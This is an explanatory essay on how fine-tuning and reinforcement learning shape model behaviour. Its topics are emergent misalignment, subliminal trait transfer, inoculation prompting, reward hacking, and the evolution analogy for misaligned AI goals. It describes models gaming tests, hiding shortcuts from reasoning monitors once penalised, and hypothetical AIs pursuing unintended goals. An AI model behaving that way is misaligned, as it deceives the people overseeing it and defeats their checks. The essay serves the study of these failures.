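Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the narrow one requires a much larger change to the weights. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that something similar happens in language models. They trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalising its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its answer probabilities on other topics had moved. In the example, such a penalty would push $s$ back to zero.

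They then compared the two solutions on efficiency (how low the training loss gets for a weight change of a given size) and stability (how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed). The broad solution did better on both, much as the general addition circuit needed smaller parameters than the memorising one. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the broad solution also affects the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does. This corresponds loosely to the factor of 3 in the example, because pretraining has already given the model a strong representation of bad conduct in general.

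Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative solution without using a penalty in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with different step-size schedules, hoping to find a run that fitted the data at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. None was clearly better, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more answers. Models with lower training loss were usually more misaligned. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although changing the step size is a fairly weak way to search for other solutions.

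Different datasets may not all lead to the same broad solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets shift their activations in nearly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the average cosine similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. So fine-tuning on one dataset can make a model broadly misaligned without activating a general "evil" direction that all the datasets share.

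The effect is also easy to misread. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Adding normal answers to the training data should work like the penalty, since it gives the model an error signal on other topics. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they used a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, to request answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

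A second dataset mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. After training on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who felt bored on a road trip. When the user felt bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The normal examples had corrected the model on questions they overlapped with, but not on questions that contained cues from the harmful examples.

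Adding the normal data afterwards was more effective. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the Python prompt. The original model never gave any, so a small part of the change remained.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

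1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the prompt, on the remaining 10,000 or so answers.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It now names cats more often than before.

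A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why this is possible. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher's weights then move by a small amount $d$. On an unrelated input $u$, the two models' outputs differ by $\nabla f(u)\cdot d$. Training the student to remove this difference moves its weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(\nabla f(u)\cdot d\big)\,\nabla f(u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta w\cdot d = \eta\,\big(\nabla f(u)\cdot d\big)^2.$$

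A square can't be negative, so for any input, the student's first step never points away from the teacher. If $d$ came from a small gradient step on some loss, then to first order, the student's step can't raise that loss either.

A model with two weights illustrates the role of the shared start. Let its liking for cats be $w_1$ and its output on a number task be $w_1+w_2$. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (1, 0), which raises its number output to 1. A student trained to match this output ends at (0.5, 0.5), with half of the teacher's liking for cats. A student that starts at (0, 2) has a number output of 2, and lowering it to 1 moves the weights to (−0.5, 1.5), so this student ends up liking cats less. In deep networks with different starting weights, the same weight also does a different job in each model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic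 Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that the student can recover the right bias from the numbers only if it shares the teacher's internal structure. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers in an answer destroys the effect.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a version with handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and extra ones that its training ignored. The student was trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits much better than chance, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. The transfer happened through the layers that both kinds of output share. It was stronger with more extra outputs, and noise worked better than real images because it affects more of the shared weights.

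The effect is less reliable in language models. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the adapter's rank, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It never appeared for dolphins, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter. Transfer also depended on the prompt. With a rank-32 adapter and the system prompt used in fine-tuning, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for a model with no adapter.

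*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of three models. With adapters, training with Adam passed on the trait, but training with plain SGD did not, even though it reached a similarly low loss.

The theorem applies to plain gradient descent on all the weights, the setting in which these experiments found nothing. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the student's first step doesn't point away from the teacher. The step's component towards the teacher can be tiny. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't cover later steps, in which the student can fit the teacher's outputs through changes unrelated to the trait. The theorem therefore explains why a hidden trait can spread through overlap, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular trait will spread.

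### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit side effects by reducing the error instead of the overlap. Developers fine-tune the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Suppose a model answers English questions in Spanish with a probability of 0.01, and the training answers are in Spanish. With cross-entropy loss, the push towards Spanish is 1 minus that probability, or 0.99. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, the probability might already be 0.95, which leaves a push of only 0.05 to change the model's general behaviour.

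In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction in the training prompts, the model learned both habits. When the prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it later answered without capitals, often in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half had the instruction about Spanish, it never used Spanish.

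The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, using the single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". One of the datasets expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code. This effect explains Betley and colleagues' earlier result with code for teaching, where the user's request already accounted for the flaws.

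Tan and colleagues' best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment in which they taught a model to answer in capitals when the system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when it named it Bob. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. The prompt's wording was the same before and after, so the difference came from what the model had learned.

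Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on code that passed the one visible test but failed others. With the best instructions, a model trained only on these cheating solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training. In four of the five cases, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

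The fifth case is a problem for the simple explanation. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, so they didn't reduce the error at the start of training, yet they still worked. Perhaps the model quickly learned to cheat when given the instruction, which left little error to change its general habits. Wording can also matter for no obvious reason. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery of users, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective.

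If training ties a behaviour to an instruction, similar instructions may bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question contains a particular formatting request. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers. They then inoculated it by adding the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Seven of ten models named Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without that line, but the rate was close to 100% with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the models identify as Hitler at substantial rates. The two prompts have opposite meanings but share most of their words, so their gradients probably overlap a lot.

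The code for teaching had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

Training a model on its own answers made an inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misalignment afterwards, but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that described this behaviour. After training, the same prompt produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if the training answers had come from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if they had come from another model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and found that every related cue it tested still raised misalignment.

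Developers also have to find the bad examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), leaving some of them without the instruction made the unwanted trait more common in normal use, and the increase tended to grow with the number missed. Mistakenly adding the instruction to good examples had little effect.

### Hitchhiking and pleiotropy

Biologists distinguish two ways that selection on one trait can change another. In genetic hitchhiking, a gene variant spreads because it lies near a beneficial one on the same chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits. The sickle-cell variant, for example, protects people with one copy against malaria and causes a serious blood disease in people with two.

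Gradient overlap is closer to pleiotropy, because one weight contributes to many outputs, just as one gene affects many traits. The mathematics is also similar. In the breeder's equation, selection on one trait changes another in proportion to the genetic covariance between them. If selection acts only on height, with a selection gradient of 0.5, and the genetic covariance between height and arm length is 0.3, average arm length rises by 0.15 per generation. The covariance corresponds to the gradient overlap, and the selection gradient corresponds to the error.

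Hitchhiking is a poorer match. Linked variants are separate pieces of DNA, and recombination, the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations, eventually separates them. Gradient descent has no such process, so two outputs that depend on the same weight stay connected until some other training signal separates them. There is selection for both Spanish and capitals in Sober's sense, because the loss measures both, though they may look like linked genes because they always appear together in Tan and colleagues' data. The student's liking for cats looks more like a passenger, because no training example mentions cats. But in the two-weight example, the change that makes the student like cats also helps lower its loss on the numbers.

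The comparison with pleiotropy fails when side effects are harmful. Natural selection acts on the whole organism, so sickle-cell disease limits the spread of the variant that causes it, even where malaria is common. A training loss measures only the model's outputs on the training inputs. If learning to give bad medical advice also makes a model praise Nazis in other conversations, the praise doesn't affect the loss unless the training data or an added penalty covers those conversations.

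## Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that is sampled

In the training described so far, every example has a target, and the gradient pushes the model towards it even if the model would never have produced it. Reinforcement learning has no targets, only a reward that scores the model's own answers. Researchers call the model's probabilities over its possible answers its policy, and methods that adjust them along the slope of the average reward are policy-gradient methods. A common one for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

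1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. A program scores each answer. In maths, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

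If one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why rare behaviour grows slowly

Consider a softmax policy with a separate logit $y_a$ for each behaviour $a$. Let $\pi_a$ be the behaviour's probability, $r_a$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Raising $y_a$ slightly increases $\pi_a$ at the rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and reduces every other probability $\pi_b$ at the rate $\pi_a\pi_b$. The slope of the average reward is therefore

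$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial y_a} = \pi_a(1-\pi_a)\,r_a - \sum_{b\neq a}\pi_a\pi_b\,r_b = \pi_a\,(r_a-\bar r).$$

Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit at this rate. The natural gradient instead measures distance between policies with the Fisher metric, which cancels the factor $\pi_a$ and leaves $dy_a/dt = r_a - \bar r$. A probability changes at the rate $\pi_a$ times the difference between its own logit's change and the average change, and here the average change is zero. So

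$$\frac{d\pi_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(r_a - \bar r),$$

which is exactly the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of the equation. In the ordinary version, the extra factor remains:

$$\frac{d\pi_a}{dt} = \pi_a\Big(\pi_a(r_a-\bar r) - \sum_b \pi_b^2\,(r_b-\bar r)\Big).$$

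Suppose there are only two behaviours, and the rarer one earns 1 while the other earns 0. The time the rarer one takes to reach a probability of one half depends heavily on which gradient training uses:

| Starting probability | Time with the natural gradient | Time with the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 500,000 |

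Making a behaviour ten times rarer adds 2.3 units to the time it takes to become common under the replicator equation, but multiplies that time by about ten under the ordinary gradient. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore treats the replicator equation as an idealisation of policy-gradient training.

The extra factor is how often the model samples the behaviour. It arises automatically because an update based on samples reinforces a behaviour only when that behaviour appears. To follow the replicator equation, a sampled update would have to divide by the behaviour's probability, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would get an update a million times as large when it appeared. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this makes the replicator version much noisier, and they propose a compromise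 that caps the correction.

A behaviour that training has almost eliminated is also slow to come back. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a player tries to match an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then the player hardly ever chooses tails, so the ordinary gradient barely raises its probability. When a third option that always loses was added, the player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game under the ordinary gradient, but stayed constant under a replicator-style rule.

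The ordinary gradient can also favour one behaviour over another that earns the same reward. Suppose behaviours A, B and C have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, and A and B each earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. Under the replicator equation, A stays twice as likely as B, so when C has fallen to 1%, A is at 66% and B at 33%. Under the ordinary gradient, when C has fallen to 1%, A is at 92% and B has fallen to 7%.

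### Behaviour that never appears

These equations average over all possible samples, so they slightly adjust the probability of even a one-in-a-million behaviour at every step. A real run draws a limited number of samples. A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 0.8% of groups of eight samples, because $1-0.999^8$ is about 0.008. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing in 80,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, the reward it would have received has no effect on the run.

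*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a type with a share of exactly zero can never grow under the replicator equation. In practice, an answer that the model never samples is in much the same position.

The probability of an unsampled answer can still change indirectly. If training cuts a common wrong answer from 50% to 40%, all the other answers gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, and a one-in-a-million answer rises to 1.2 in a million. Shared weights can have a much larger effect, since rewarding one answer also raises the probability of others whose gradients overlap with its own.

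Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) derives the policy that such training would reach if it could try every answer. This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A rare answer overtakes a common one only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that starts a thousand times rarer than another needs a reward more than 0.69 higher to overtake it. An answer that starts a million times rarer needs a reward more than 1.38 higher, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1.

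### Whether training only amplifies the base model

If training can strengthen only what the model samples, it may only make a base model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem, but a pass@256 of 92%.

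Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

This is roughly the pattern that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported. They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition maths problems, using GRPO with groups of eight and no penalty for moving away from the base model. These are the percentages of problems solved:

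| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues also tested publicly available models that other teams had trained on maths and programming, and their own model, trained on geometry problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds. On one set of 30 competition problems, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 and four others.

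Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score when it gets hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the 25 it solved, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where guessing hardly ever works.

There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 far more than pass@256, but weaker evidence that it reduces pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model on new problems. They also found that a model could gain at every $k$ by imitating answers from a stronger model. Imitation supplies the target answers, so it doesn't depend on what the model would have sampled itself.

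Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled what their base models had learned by pretraining them on different mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets. They then applied reinforcement learning to these models, which had 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning amplified one style of answer from the mixture, while the others collapsed. Training on easy maths questions also improved performance on harder ones.

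Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning, which they call ProRL, can train a model to solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, makes a similar argument about an agent that answers questions by searching large document collections. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score out of $k$ attempts was higher than the base model's at every $k$ tested, and its best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16. For a second version of the agent, training excluded the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained agent still solved 37.2% of them at least some of the time, so it must have improved on them through what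 it learned from other questions.

But 16 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 5% chance of success fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more attempts to catch up with the trained ones. The result shows that the agent's skills transferred to other questions, but not that the base model lacked them.

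### How new strategies arise

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by building a task in which they could check every step. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings, and a model learns from random sequences of expansions and contractions. If *c* can expand to *ae* and *a* to *bc*, the model can contract *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. During reinforcement learning, the model then has to contract a long string to a single letter, and it is rewarded only if it gives the right final letter in the right format.

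The model could write at most 256 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce one at a time. At difficulty 1, a solution with one rule per step fits within this limit, and each further level needs one more step than the last. The base model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level:

| Difficulty | Problems the base model solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
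| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After training, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine several rules, such as contracting *bae* directly to *a*. Early in training, it mainly got better at using single rules. Its use of shortcuts started to increase after about 5,000 steps, and by about step 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule contractions. Late in training, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

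This is consistent with the sampling limit, because the model never had to find a complete solution to a hard problem by chance. Most of the training problems were at difficulty 1, where it could earn a reward with the skills it had, and a shortcut found on one problem works on others. Suppose a hard problem needs five shortcuts, each with an independent probability of 0.1, so that the probability of the whole solution is one in 100,000. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each shortcut to 0.5, the whole solution's probability rises to about 3%, and it will appear in about one in five groups of eight samples.

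When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. Raising the total number of contractions without putting more of them in sequence didn't help. So pretraining had to give the base model practice at chaining the rules as well as knowledge of each one.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. They made 160 of the test problems too long to solve one step at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved these even in 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it solved 57 of them within 16 attempts. In seven of the nine circuits that the researchers checked, it also correctly used a simplification that it had never seen demonstrated and that no training problem had required.

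Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested more directly how much success a model needs at the start. The task had two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 40719 into 07194 and then 37194. Qu taught small language models both operations separately, then gave some of them up to 300 examples that combined the two. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning on problems with two to four operations. These are the results in per cent for Qwen3-1.7B on new problems:

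| Combined examples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

Without examples that combined the operations, the model performed each one perfectly but never combined them successfully, so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen. With 100 such examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 nearly as much as pass@1. With 300, the model could already solve most of the problems in 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning mostly improved pass@1, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

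A second model, Gemma-3-1B, had also solved none of the new problems without combined examples, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning began, the model had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. A handful of successes in 128,000 attempts had apparently been enough. A test of 150 problems was too small to reveal such rare successes, so a pass@k of zero on a test set doesn't guarantee that training will fail.

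Rewards for partial progress can also help when complete successes are rare. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular line from a film. With a reward only for the exact line, a model that initially produced it 3.52% of the time reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.48% reached 10%, and one that never produced it in 10,000 samples stayed at zero. Rewarding similarity to the line instead raised the model that started at 0.48% to nearly 50%.

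They did the same with a single competition maths problem, which a model initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, and also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model. But in their successful experiments, the behaviour was rare but far from absent at the start, at about 0.5% and 3.9%. A version of the model trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% even with the detailed reward, although it learned to earn credit for some of the steps.

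A teacher can also provide the missing successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the researchers first located problems at or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, then gave the model a teacher's guidance on them before reinforcement learning. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families.

These experiments seem to partly reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Training mostly amplifies existing solutions when the base model already finds complete ones fairly often. It can build new strategies when the model samples useful parts and earns rewards for them, either on easier problems or through partial credit. If the model earns no reward at the start, training does neither. Whether a combination of familiar steps counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Li and Liu propose calling an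 ability new only if the model couldn't practically have produced it before, given a stated budget for sampling and search.

### Selection for a high score

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests but doesn't work. In Sober's terms, reinforcement learning selects for a high score, and for good work only to the extent that good work raises the score.

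Clay and colleagues' similarity reward shows this on a small scale. Models that had learned the film line before reinforcement learning began produced the exact line less often with the similarity reward than with the exact-match reward, probably because a close copy earned most of the points. The researchers also had to penalise long answers, since a model could otherwise earn the exact-match reward by rambling until the line appeared.

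In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter task, the program checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid step could still earn the full reward. Invalid steps nevertheless stayed rare under GRPO, but they were much more common when the researchers trained the model to imitate its own successful answers. Suppose four answers in a group of eight succeed, and an invalid step appears in three of the successes and all four failures. Imitation strengthens the step because it appears in three of the four answers the model copies. In GRPO, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1, so the step gets a net push of 3 − 4 = −1, which weakens it. Comparing successes with failures therefore removes many steps that appear in successful answers without contributing to them, but it does not remove invalid steps that raise the score.

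A model's score can improve even when the reward doesn't select for better answers. Clay and colleagues also gave models random rewards, unrelated to the quality of their answers. A Qwen maths model improved when trained this way on only 100 maths problems, but an OLMo model fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths questions after similar training. Random rewards resemble genetic drift more than selection, because chance determines which answers are strengthened or weakened. The researchers suggest that such narrow training makes a model more certain of the answers it already favours, which helps if those answers are usually right.

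The sampling limit also applies to reward hacking. Suppose a hack would earn the maximum score, but the model has only a one-in-a-million chance of trying it in each sample. If that probability doesn't change, the model has about a 92% chance of never trying the hack in a run of 80,000 samples, and about a 45% chance in a run of 800,000. Two runs with the same model and reward can therefore end differently because only one of them found the hack. A model that finishes training without hacking may simply never have tried it, so its good behaviour isn't evidence that the reward favours honest work.

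Training would not have removed the hack either. A penalty can directly reduce the probability only of behaviour that the model samples, so a harmful behaviour that never appears during training keeps roughly its original probability, apart from indirect effects through shared weights. It may be more likely to appear later, when people use the model far more often or give it different tasks.

Penalties also select only against the behaviour they measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The penalty cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

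## What human evolution shows about trained models

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't give an AI the goals they want by rewarding the behaviour they want. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. Their best-known argument for this compares AI training with human evolution:

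1. Natural selection optimised humans for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations, including copies in relatives they helped.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, as their use of contraception shows.
3. Gradient descent is a similar process, which blindly adjusts the inside of a system until its outward behaviour scores well.
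4. Trained AIs will therefore want things that their makers did not intend.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) uses sugar as an example. Prehistoric humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, so a liking for sweetness spread, rather than a desire for calories. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might come to want something that accompanied approval during training. With more power, it might drug people to make them express happiness.

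Gradient descent and natural selection share equations, but those equations can't settle this question because they describe how traits spread, not what an agent will want. The book's full conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, needs further premises. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers would struggle to notice and correct unwanted goals, and that some of these goals would appear only after an AI had gained new options or built other AIs.

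### Whether evolution had a single objective

Kaj Sotala disputes the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light colour and 80 of one for dark colour. The breeder lets mostly the lighter moths reproduce, so each light variant leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one leaves 32.5. These fitness values measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths, but it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness.

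In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote, and later bacteria that make neither. The population is then vulnerable to the toxin again, and the cycle restarts. By contrast, developers who train an image classifier keep the selection criterion fixed, so Sotala expects AIs to be more likely than humans to do what their training selected for.

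Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this. In Sober's terms, evolution selected for a taste for sugar and for protectiveness in parents, but not for a desire to maximise fitness, which would explain why people lack that desire. Similarly, gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss on the training data, which need not include a desire for low loss.

But Sotala's objection affects what counts as a failure. Zack Davis makes a similar point in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia suggests that evolution optimised humans to find mates, hunt, gather food, win allies and avoid disease. People still want most of those things, so on this description evolution mostly produced what it selected for.

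### Whether humans abandoned the objective

Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to look after them. People limited their families long before modern contraception, through infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. He thinks people still weigh children against their other goals much as they always did.

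Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of objection in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book. People compete for promotions far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Between 1950 and 2023, births per woman fell in every region of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness and leaves a child's personality unchanged, but replaces all the DNA in the child's cells with different molecular machinery. They expect nearly all parents would eventually accept it, although it would end the spread of their genes.

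Both sides can be right, because people may have kept the desires that selection gave them without ever having had a desire for fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares makes the modest claim that people don't literally maximise fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. He separates this from the stronger claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness. Falling birth rates support the modest claim, but they don't show how far an AI's goals would drift from human welfare or whether it would value goodness that weakly.

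One reason humans don't aim at fitness is that nobody had the concept until recently. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagined agents that eat only because they have worked out that food helps them reproduce. He pointed out that it is hard to build something that can reason this well. A taste for sugar doesn't require such reasoning.

Human evolution can't show what happens when an agent understands the objective during training, because our ancestors never understood inclusive genetic fitness. Language models are different, according to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. A current model can define inclusive genetic fitness and list the traits that people would want in an ideal dog, so developers can try to connect its behaviour to concepts it already has. But a model can understand a goal without having it, as when a base model writes convincing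 lines for a villain.

### Learning within a lifetime

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the third premise. Evolution shapes a genome, the genome builds a brain with its own reward signals, and the brain then learns for a lifetime, so evolution influences a person's values only indirectly. Pope estimates that at two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years evolution takes to make one. When the person dies, everything the brain has learned is lost except what culture passes on. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that people go on to use.

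In the argument from contraception and sucralose, the ancestral environment corresponds to training and the modern world to deployment. Pope replies that modern people learned their behaviour in the modern world, so comparing them with ancestral people means comparing two systems trained on different data, rather than one system before and after deployment.

To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it a training signal that did not include human values, optimise it billions of times more than the outer process, and never intervene. Pope considers this a terrible way to build an AI, even for someone who cares only about its abilities. He thinks learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison than evolution, though he adds that this is a very low bar.

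The strength of his objection depends on how much of human motivation is learned. Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11's question about the two processes, agreed that evolution mostly produces a learning algorithm. He also described a rival school of thought, associated with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which lifetime learning matters less. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school.

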